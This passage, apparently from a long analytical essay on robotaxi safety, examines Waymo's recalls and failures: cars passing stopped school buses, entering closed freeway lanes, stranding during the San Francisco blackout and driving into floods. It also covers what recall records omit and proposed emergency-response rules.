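- The software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo's software already used all of this information. A test suite that covered every combination of two or three of these conditions could still have missed the collision, because the collision required all four at once.

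The date of Waymo's recall over collisions with gates and chains is a poor guide to when the company learned of the hazard. Waymo says it had already identified these obstacles as an area for improvement when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. NHTSA cited seven collisions, the earliest from December 2022, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency. The last happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still installing the final update across its fleet. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) the following May, more than four months after every car had the update.

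The hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The car had interpreted the officer's directions correctly, so Waymo's list of risks already included police directions. The car failed after it lost sight of the officer, which may resemble Uber's mistake in Tempe, where the software kept discarding a pedestrian's tracking history.

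Waymo also knew that its cars had a duty around school buses. Its software had a feature designed specifically to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and its engineers were tracking how often cars passed buses with their stop arms out. The evidence that Waymo had considered roadworks before April 2026 is weaker, although no developer could plausibly have overlooked them. After the April incidents, Waymo certainly knew that its cars could drive into closed sections of freeway.

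In the school bus recall and some of the freeway cases, the car had two duties and gave priority to the wrong one. It moved out of a school bus's way when it should have stayed still, or it avoided another freeway hazard by driving into a construction zone. A safety case can list both duties, and the car can pass separate tests of each, without anyone checking what it does when they conflict. Engineers need tests in which the duties conflict to find this kind of failure, but they don't need to add a new risk dimension.

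### School buses before and after the fix

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict other road users' intentions. After this update, the software could classify a Waymo car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car drive on to clear the way. The feature that made the car move already existed, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates this behaviour to the August release.

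An update can therefore break something that used to work. Any earlier tests in which the car waited correctly for a bus were tests of the old software, and Waymo would have had to repeat them, with a long enough wait, to notice the change.

Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then continued past it. Media reports prompted a federal investigation on October 17, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such incidents. The company installed a correction across the fleet between November 5 and 17 and filed the recall in December.

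The number of incidents depends on who is counting.

| Source of the count | Incidents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12 citations linked to this defect | September 25 to November 14, 2025 |
| Texas officials | At least 19 illegal passings | From the start of the school year to early December 2025 |
| Austin school district | 20 illegal passings | The school year up to early January 2026 |
| Atlanta schools | 6 violations | Not stated |

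The Texas count comes from Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The later Austin count comes from Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), and the Atlanta count comes from St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Waymo counted only citations it attributed to this defect, while the schools counted all violations regardless of cause.

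In one Austin case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. GovTech reported that the district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency has not determined the causes and is investigating them as part of the query. The total number of incidents is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

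NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but without the total, it's hard to tell whether incidents became less frequent. The defect was active for about eight weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after it lasted almost a year. If there were 20 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 30 in the next 35 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. If there were 100 in the later period, the weekly rate would have risen slightly.

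Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. A later change may have worked, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

If the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones, the fix failed. If they had a different cause, such as not recognizing a bus in poor light, the system failed to handle another case of a known duty. Adding "school buses" to a list of risks would not have helped in either case.

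### Freeway closures

Waymo's cars kept entering closed parts of freeways after three separate attempts to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, issued a recall and updated its software |
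| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cars entered closed lanes | Waymo updated its software on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11 |

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how a robotaxi alarmed its passengers, a San Francisco couple, in May when it sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

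According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the June remedy's new software recognized construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it avoids planned closures and made more remote help available to cars that enter a construction zone. It began updating cars on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

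The published accounts mention no further entries until October 1, 14 weeks later. By late September, the remedy could easily have seemed successful. Waymo may have introduced new software in the autumn or started driving more on freeways, or its cars may not have encountered the kind of closure they still handled badly.

The November 6 update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three cars entered such lanes three days later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that on November 10 another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety".

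By November 18, Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It filed the recall on November 19 and was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

The clearest case of a failed fix in Waymo's public record occurred on November 9, when its cars entered lanes closed off by cones. Cars had driven between cones into closed lanes in May, and Waymo had described that problem to NHTSA in June and announced a remedy.

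Why it failed is less clear. Engineers may have tested the new software mostly on reconstructions of the April and May closures, which would leave other layouts untested. The procedures for planned closures also depend on advance notice, so they would do little when a road crew closes a different lane from the one it announced. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, but the November recall also covers the sixth, so differences in how the newer system handles closures could be part of the problem.

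Of the 16 entries with an exact published date, 15 happened on three days. Several cars with the same software probably met the same closure and made the same mistake, much as two cars had hit the same towed pickup. The 24 entries since April therefore represent fewer than 24 independent failures. But the clustering increases the danger to road crews, because one mistake can send several cars towards them in a single day. As a simple safeguard, Waymo could reroute the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a closed lane, even before engineers know what went wrong.

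### The police traffic break

The car that tried to pass the highway patrol had met a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that a police car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all lanes so nobody can pass. Officers use this to clear debris or slow traffic before it reaches a crash. They give no hand signals and put out no cones, and the lanes ahead may look empty.

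Waymo's tests may have had no way to describe a police car that closes a road by how it moves, in which case a dimension was missing. Or Waymo may have tested traffic breaks and still handled this one badly. Traffic breaks are common enough in California that a local driver or police officer could have suggested testing them.

Hogan argues that driving is a social activity with "a million more what-ifs", which developers will have to solve as they come up. Some general rules could reduce that number. For example, a rule never to pass a slow police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on would cover most traffic breaks, whatever their cause. The rule would need exceptions, though, because an officer may wave traffic past.

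### A good crash record and repeated failures

According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Fortune reported the analysis in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Rivers cites another Waymo figure, 95% fewer serious crashes.

These figures are compatible with the recalls because an injury crash rate doesn't count a car that passes a school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus defect and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries that autumn.

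Even if some of these incidents had caused injuries, the overall reduction in injury crashes would barely have changed. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, which is 82% fewer. If each of the 13 construction-zone entries in April and May had been a crash that injured a road worker, Waymo would have had 193, or about 81% fewer, and a reader of the overall figure would hardly notice the problem.

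A more useful measure for those workers would be how often Waymo's cars enter the closed lanes they encounter. Entering 11 closures in October and November would be a failure rate of about 2% if the cars encountered 500, but about 0.02% if they encountered 50,000. Waymo has not published the number, and a fair comparison would also need the rate for human drivers, who sometimes drive into work zones too.

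The lack of injuries is also weak evidence that the entries were harmless. With eleven entries and no collisions, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in four such entries would end in a collision. That limit is too low if several cars entered the same closure under the same conditions.

California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving removed a specific danger while preserving much of the benefit, because the robotaxis kept running on city streets. Waymo can reasonably object that the bar could still lead to deaths if passengers switch to human drivers. But the bar fits Koopman and Widen's argument that a good overall record doesn't excuse a known problem that a developer can fix or avoid, and the case for it is stronger because Waymo's first remedy didn't work.

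Before deciding on the school bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo still recalled the software, so it didn't treat the comparison with human drivers as decisive.

### What recall records leave out

A defect appears in the recall record only if someone notices it, the company or NHTSA considers it a safety defect, and the company files a report. Problems that people outside the company can easily observe are more likely to appear there. For example, schools count violations, road crews see cars drive past their cones, and passengers post videos. A car that often misjudges gaps on an empty street at night may leave evidence only in the company's logs.

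Developers can also correct a problem in a routine software update without a recall. Waymo had fully deployed its corrections for towed vehicles, poles and gates before it filed the recall reports. It has probably corrected other weaknesses that it didn't consider safety defects, and the public can't tell how many.

Serious events don't always lead to recalls, at least not quickly. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. None of the recalls in the table resulted from that collision, and investigators may conclude that the car had no defect.

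This makes recall counts a poor way to rank developers. A company with many recalls may have worse software, more cars on the road, better monitoring, or a lower threshold for filing. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox issued two recalls of 270 vehicles each in May 2025, one after a collision with a car in Las Vegas and the other after a collision with an e-scooter rider in San Francisco. Waymo's recall over gates and chains that month covered 1,212 vehicles. Because Zoox's fleet is smaller, fewer recalls wouldn't show that its software has fewer rare problems.

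Tesla's crash record is harder to use than Waymo's. US developers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and Waymo's reports include public descriptions. In 2025, Tesla had the agency withhold the descriptions in its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. Without them, outsiders can count Tesla's crashes but can't sort them by type or see whether the same mistake keeps happening. Tesla's early robotaxis also carried human safety monitors, who may have prevented incidents that a driverless car would have had.

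Baidu runs most of its robotaxis in China, where NHTSA has no authority. In August 2025, one fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger on board. The public learned of it through videos and news reports. Such sources can show that a car failed at a roadworks site, but they rarely show whether the developer already knew of the problem or had tried to fix it.

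## Floods, blackouts and earthquakes

Most of Waymo's recalls concern mistakes a single car can make on an ordinary day. A storm or a power cut can affect hundreds of cars within the same hour, along with the staff, phone networks and depots they depend on.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

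Waymo's software was programmed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that a car may still request confirmation of its choice from staff. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. Staff fell behind, and the cars waiting for replies added to the congestion.

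The outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). City AM's *Waymo’s Black Mirror moment raises questions for London launch* quotes Waymo as attributing some of the delays to the outage's "impact on local connectivity".

A little after 7 p.m., about six hours after the outage began, Waymo announced that it was suspending the service, and its cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon (Mission Local, 2025). In between, it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves.

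The figure of 7,000 covers only successes, and Waymo's account gives no count of failures. If one attempt in a hundred had left a car stuck at the junction, there would have been about 70 blocked junctions.

### How a queue stops a fleet

A procedure that works for each car can fail for the fleet. Suppose 300 cars are in a blacked-out part of a city. Each moving car requests confirmation once an hour on average, and staff can answer four requests a minute. The fleet starts by making five requests a minute, so a queue forms. It grows until 60 cars are standing at junctions and the 240 still moving make only four requests a minute, which staff can keep up with.

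In general, if $N$ cars each make $r$ requests a minute while moving and staff can answer $c$ requests a minute, the number of cars waiting settles near

$$W = N - \frac{c}{r} \quad \text{when } rN > c,$$

and each car waits about $W/c$ minutes.

| Situation | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 150 cars | Almost none | Short |
| 300 cars | 60 | 15 minutes |
| 300 cars, and network trouble halves what staff can answer | 180 | 90 minutes |
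| 300 cars that ask half as often | Almost none | Short |
| 300 cars that ask half as often, with the same network trouble | 60 | 30 minutes |

A developer that ran 150 cars through a blackout would have seen no problem. This matches Waymo's account that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, that corresponds to the cars asking less often, which removes the queue when the phone network works but only shortens it when the network is struggling. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

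### Whether anyone had listed the problem

Waymo's release criteria already covered stranding, since they include impeded progress, and the company had also planned for traffic signals losing power. The missing dimension was more likely the number of cars that need help at the same time. A simulation of one car at one junction without working signals has no parameter for how many other cars are waiting for the same staff, so Waymo could have tested every kind of junction without discovering that a queue would form.

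This classification is tentative. Waymo's operations staff may have planned for outages of various sizes but not for one this large, in which case the outage would be an unhandled value. Outsiders can't determine this without seeing those plans.

Experts disagreed about whether the failure was foreseeable. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who founded iRobot, called it an inevitable edge case and told City AM that "there's something you hadn't considered" even when you think you have solved many problems. Koopman wrote that the failure was "entirely foreseeable". Koopman has the better case. Power cuts are common, and a developer can work out the length of a queue from the size of its fleet and the number of its staff before any blackout. He and Widen had also described a precedent, a mass stranding that happened after a concert overloaded a phone network.

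Elon Musk posted that the outage had not affected Tesla's robotaxis. That is weak evidence about Tesla's software, because its early robotaxis carried people who could take over.

A fleet can also stop together without a disaster. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *После сбоев Waymo США хотят ввести единые правила для роботакси*, on a Russian technology site, that dozens of Waymo cars stopped in the road during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations on July 4, 2026. Some ran out of battery in the heavy traffic and had to be towed. Battery charge is easy to overlook as a risk dimension because a car on an ordinary trip returns to a depot long before its charge runs low. After a few hours in a jam, a car that could have driven away needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same jam.

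### The San Antonio flood

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and "proceeded at reduced speed". According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the water then swept the car into a creek in San Antonio.

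Waymo restricted its operations the same day. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- or sixth-generation system. According to the recall report, on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. Waymo left the report's field for the cause blank.

Flooding was already on Waymo's list of risks before the recall. The car identified the water as a danger. Four months earlier, on December 25, Waymo had paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. In February, the company had shown a simulated flooded cul-de-sac.

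The record better fits an unhandled combination of flooding and higher speeds. Electrek (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had found room for improvement with flooded lanes "specific to higher-speed roadways", which suggests that the cars handled water acceptably on slower streets, or that Waymo believed they did.

Road speed matters for at least two reasons. A car braking gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 53 metres from 40 mph, so on the faster road it has to assess the water from much further away. Stopping in a fast lane also risks a collision from behind. Waymo's software may have balanced that danger against the water incorrectly, much as it prioritized the wrong duty in some of the freeway closures. The car detected the water early enough to slow down, so a bad decision is more likely than late detection, but the report doesn't include the distance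 at which the car detected it.

A dimension may still have been missing, because the danger of a flooded road depends on how deep the water is and how fast it is moving. If little water gets in, a 2.2-tonne car with a footprint of about 9 square metres floats once the water is roughly 25 cm above its floor, since each 10 cm lifts with a force equal to the weight of about 0.9 tonnes. The sideways push grows with the square of the water's speed, so doubling the speed makes it four times as strong. A test in half a metre of still water in an underpass would therefore reveal little about shallower water pouring across a road towards a creek. The recall report doesn't mention depth or current, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's tests varied either of them.

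### The interim remedy and Atlanta

Waymo's immediate response was to narrow the ODD to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In a statement to Transport Topics (*Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*), Waymo described this as limiting access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur.

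The interim remedy was meant to keep cars away from water and didn't have to change what they do when they meet it, so it depended on someone predicting where the water would be. On May 20, one month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo told AJC (2026) that such alerts are only one of its inputs, and blamed the "unpredicted and rapid nature" of the storm. One car needed recovery and "a handful" of others were held up. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in water almost up to its headlights.

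Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was in another car. A trip that normally takes her 20 minutes lasted two and a half hours, because the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out by itself.
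- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left-hand lane were getting through. An agent reversed it out again.

These details come from only one passenger's account, but they don't match the defect in the recall very well. The recall concerned higher-speed roads, not parking lots. The San Antonio car had recognized the water as dangerous, while a car that enters water at normal speed probably hasn't. The bridge suggests another gap, since a human driver would have watched which lane the other cars were using. Waymo had described the defect by the circumstances of the first incident, and that description was too narrow to cover what happened in the later storm.

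The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis keep driving into floods* concluded that a software patch had failed, but the federal documents describe the interim remedy as map changes and new limits on where and when the cars operate. Waymo should have learned from Atlanta that its forecasts couldn't keep cars out of floods. The events there did not test its new software for handling water, which was still in development.

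The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo didn't answer. A limit based on weather forecasts wouldn't protect against such a flood on a dry day.

Waymo paused its service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin after the floods, with more rain expected, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

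### The missing final remedy and the November storm

NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to Waymo dated May 11, notes that the company had not yet supplied a final remedy. By contrast, NHTSA recorded new software within weeks in the recall over freeway construction zones. It is unclear whether Waymo has finished the equivalent software for floods, and the press accounts of its troubles in November don't mention any.

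On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and had already reduced its operations, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). At about 10:20 a.m., one of its cars stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026) reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists a second disabled car, on Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 a.m.

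Reducing the fleet limits the harm but is unlikely to prevent every incident. Suppose each car on the road has a 1% chance of meeting water it can't cross that morning. With 800 cars, the developer should expect eight such encounters. With 400 it should expect four, and the chance of at least one is still 98%. To get that chance below 5%, the developer would have to cut the fleet to five cars.

The car on Oak Street stopped, as the San Antonio car should have, but a bystander complained that it had stopped in the shallowest of the flooded lanes. A developer that scores only whether a car enters deep water would count this as a success, even though the car blocked traffic. Developers need to score blocked traffic as well, and a car has to compare the lanes to do well on both measures.

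Another rider spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times. He could no longer reach support and guessed that too many people were calling at once. If he was right, Waymo was again short of staff during a city-wide emergency, eleven months after the blackout, this time for passenger support.

Firefighters also rescued two people from human-driven cars stuck in floodwater that morning. A fair assessment would compare how often human drivers and autonomous vehicles got stuck, but nobody has published those rates.

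### What the ODD taxonomies cover

The British taxonomy PAS 1883 lists flooded roads and standing water under road surface conditions, and connectivity under environmental conditions. A developer that worked through it carefully would have had entries for two of the main factors in these events. The taxonomies cover the other factors much less well, because they describe the surroundings of a single vehicle.

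| Attribute | Event where it mattered | Place in the ODD taxonomies |
|---|---|---|
| Water on the road | San Antonio, Atlanta, San Francisco | Listed |
| Type of road, as a guide to speed | San Antonio | Listed |
| Phone coverage | Blackout | Listed, as connectivity |
| Speed of the water, and depth in each lane | San Antonio, Atlanta, San Francisco | Finer detail that the developer would have to add |
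| Number of cars that need help at once | Blackout, perhaps the November storm | No natural place |
| Battery charge after hours in a jam | July 4 | No natural place |
| Warning time before conditions change | Atlanta | No natural place |
| Somewhere safe to put the fleet | Atlanta, for one car | No natural place |

The entries that don't fit naturally anywhere are the fleet operator's responsibility. Waymo classes them as in-service operational hazards, the one class without its own performance criterion, so no dedicated criterion covered the blackout.

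Even listed attributes offer limited protection, because testers often vary them one at a time. Suppose a large power cut and an overloaded phone network each occur on one day in 1,000. An engineer who assumes they are independent would expect both on one day in a million, or about once in 2,700 years, and might reasonably not test the combination. But if half of all large power cuts also overload the phone network, both happen about once every five and a half years.

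Disasters can also change which traffic rules apply. During the blackout, police took over some junctions, and the four-way-stop rule no longer applies once an officer is directing traffic. The hand-signal recall that Rivers reported the following November concerned a related weakness. An engineer who tested dark signals without officers, and officers at working signals, could miss a problem that appears only when an officer directs traffic at a dark signal.

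### Earthquakes, wildfires, hurricanes and tsunamis

After the blackout, Koopman said that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes him calling the outage "just a shot across the bow". Axios also warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

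These predictions of how a robotaxi fleet would behave in an earthquake are based on a blackout. The table's middle two columns are also conjecture about what each disaster would require. Only the last column describes events that have happened to Waymo's cars.

| Disaster | Likely warning | Why stopping or parking could be dangerous | Nearest documented event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds at most | Damaged bridges, falling debris, blocked routes for rescuers | Dark signals and phone trouble in December 2025 |
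| Wildfire evacuation | Minutes to days | One stopped car can close the only road out | Cars stuck in heavy traffic on July 4 |
| Hurricane | Usually days | A depot near the coast may flood | Storm pauses in May and November 2026 |
| Tsunami | Minutes to hours | The kerb may lie in the path of the wave | None |

A hurricane is probably the easiest of the four for an operator to handle, because there is time to move every car to high ground. An earthquake is the hardest, because the cars would be spread across the city with passengers inside, signals and phones might fail within the same minute, and the depots might have no electricity for charging. If Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, as it did on the night of the blackout, some would stop under damaged structures or on streets that fire engines need.

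During an evacuation, police may open every lane of a highway to outbound traffic, so driving on what is normally the wrong side becomes correct. An autonomous car that won't do this because of its training blocks an escape route. Smoke could degrade its sensors at the same time.

Koopman's demand would be hard to satisfy with driving records, because a fleet's exposure to earthquakes depends on how many years it operates in each city, not on how many miles it drives. A developer could test the parts that don't depend on the details of the earthquake. It could simulate the entire fleet, cut the connection to a growing share of the cars, and count how many would be blocking a lane after 30 minutes. It could also hold an exercise with a city where tow crews must clear a set number of cars without phones. For this to be a real test, the developer would have to state the pass mark in advance.

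Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to interact with its cars. This training helps when a firefighter has to move one car, but it does not simulate a loss of contact with hundreds of them.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both argue that operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. The queue example supports their argument, because doubling the fleet without changing the type of car or adding staff increased the backlog from zero to 60 stuck cars. Regulators who based a permit on a pilot service would not have detected this problem.

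### What authorities have asked for

California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded to the blackout by talking to Waymo and other developers about emergencies. It said it was also writing rules to make remote drivers meet "high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness".

Texas went further in June 2026, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. Its new regulations will require robotaxi operators to have licences and emergency response plans, and will strengthen oversight of their fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

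In July, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill in Congress called the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. As Darth Sahara summarizes it, every operator of driverless cars would have to:

- give emergency services its plans in advance;
- keep a line to public authorities open around the clock;
- have procedures that stop its cars from blocking roads;
- show that it can quickly remove disabled cars and reroute the others;
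- obey official limits on driving in particular areas.

San Francisco's authorities supported the bill, but Congress had not passed it by the end of July. In September, San Diego's city council also called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

The bill is strong on completeness because most of its duties concern outcomes and so apply whatever the cause. An operator that can clear its disabled cars quickly can do so after a flood, a blackout or an event nobody foresaw. The quantitative risk norm has the same advantage over a list of situations.

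However, these duties are only as effective as the tests used to check them. An emergency plan may depend on working phones, and a 24-hour line to the authorities may run over the same network that the disaster has knocked out. Removing ten cars on a quiet afternoon also doesn't show that a company could remove 200 at rush hour with the traffic lights off.

### Withdrawing the service

Taking cars off the road is the only remedy that works against hazards nobody has listed. For example, a parked car won't drive into moving floodwater that its software can't handle. But an operator needs enough warning to take cars off the road, and the amount of warning Waymo has had varies widely.

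| Date | Warning | When Waymo withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| December 20, 2025, San Francisco | None | About six hours after the power failed |
| December 25, 2025, San Francisco | Flash flood warning early that morning | The same day |
| May 2026, Atlanta | Flooding came before the official advisory | After cars got stuck |
| November 18, 2026, Bay Area | Hours | After cars had stalled, with the fleet already reduced |
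| November 23, 2026, Bay Area | At least a day | At 4 a.m., ahead of the forecast storms |

The last entry is the best example of the remedy working. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the pause on a Sunday, citing forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high "king tides", and began it the next morning. Astronomers can predict king tides long in advance. These tides can flood a street without rain, so an operator that monitored only rainfall would miss them.

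An operator also needs somewhere to put the cars. If its depots can take in ten cars a minute, bringing in 800 cars takes 80 minutes even when every road is clear. Cars that can't get back have to park on the street. In Atlanta, the car got stuck in a flooded parking lot while looking for a safe place to pull over. A developer could reduce this risk by surveying parking places in advance and mapping the ground's height and the nearby fire stations.

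Withdrawing robotaxis can also harm the public, because some passengers will travel instead with human drivers, who may be more likely to crash in the same storm. This mattered less on November 23, when city officials were asking people to avoid nonessential travel. It would matter much more before a hurricane or a wildfire, when people without cars need to evacuate. If robotaxis have replaced other transport by then, withdrawing them could leave those people stranded.

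Operators also have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Pausing for every flash flood warning will often lose them a day's business when little rain falls, but waiting until the streets flood will repeat what happened in Atlanta. Waymo waited too long on the 18th, then paused before the storms in late November. It hasn't published the threshold it uses.

A fleet that is taken off the road before each storm also collects little data on storms, which can make the developer's list of hazards look more complete than it is. To avoid this, the developer could stop passenger service but keep a few cars out in bad weather with human drivers, and record the hazards they encounter.
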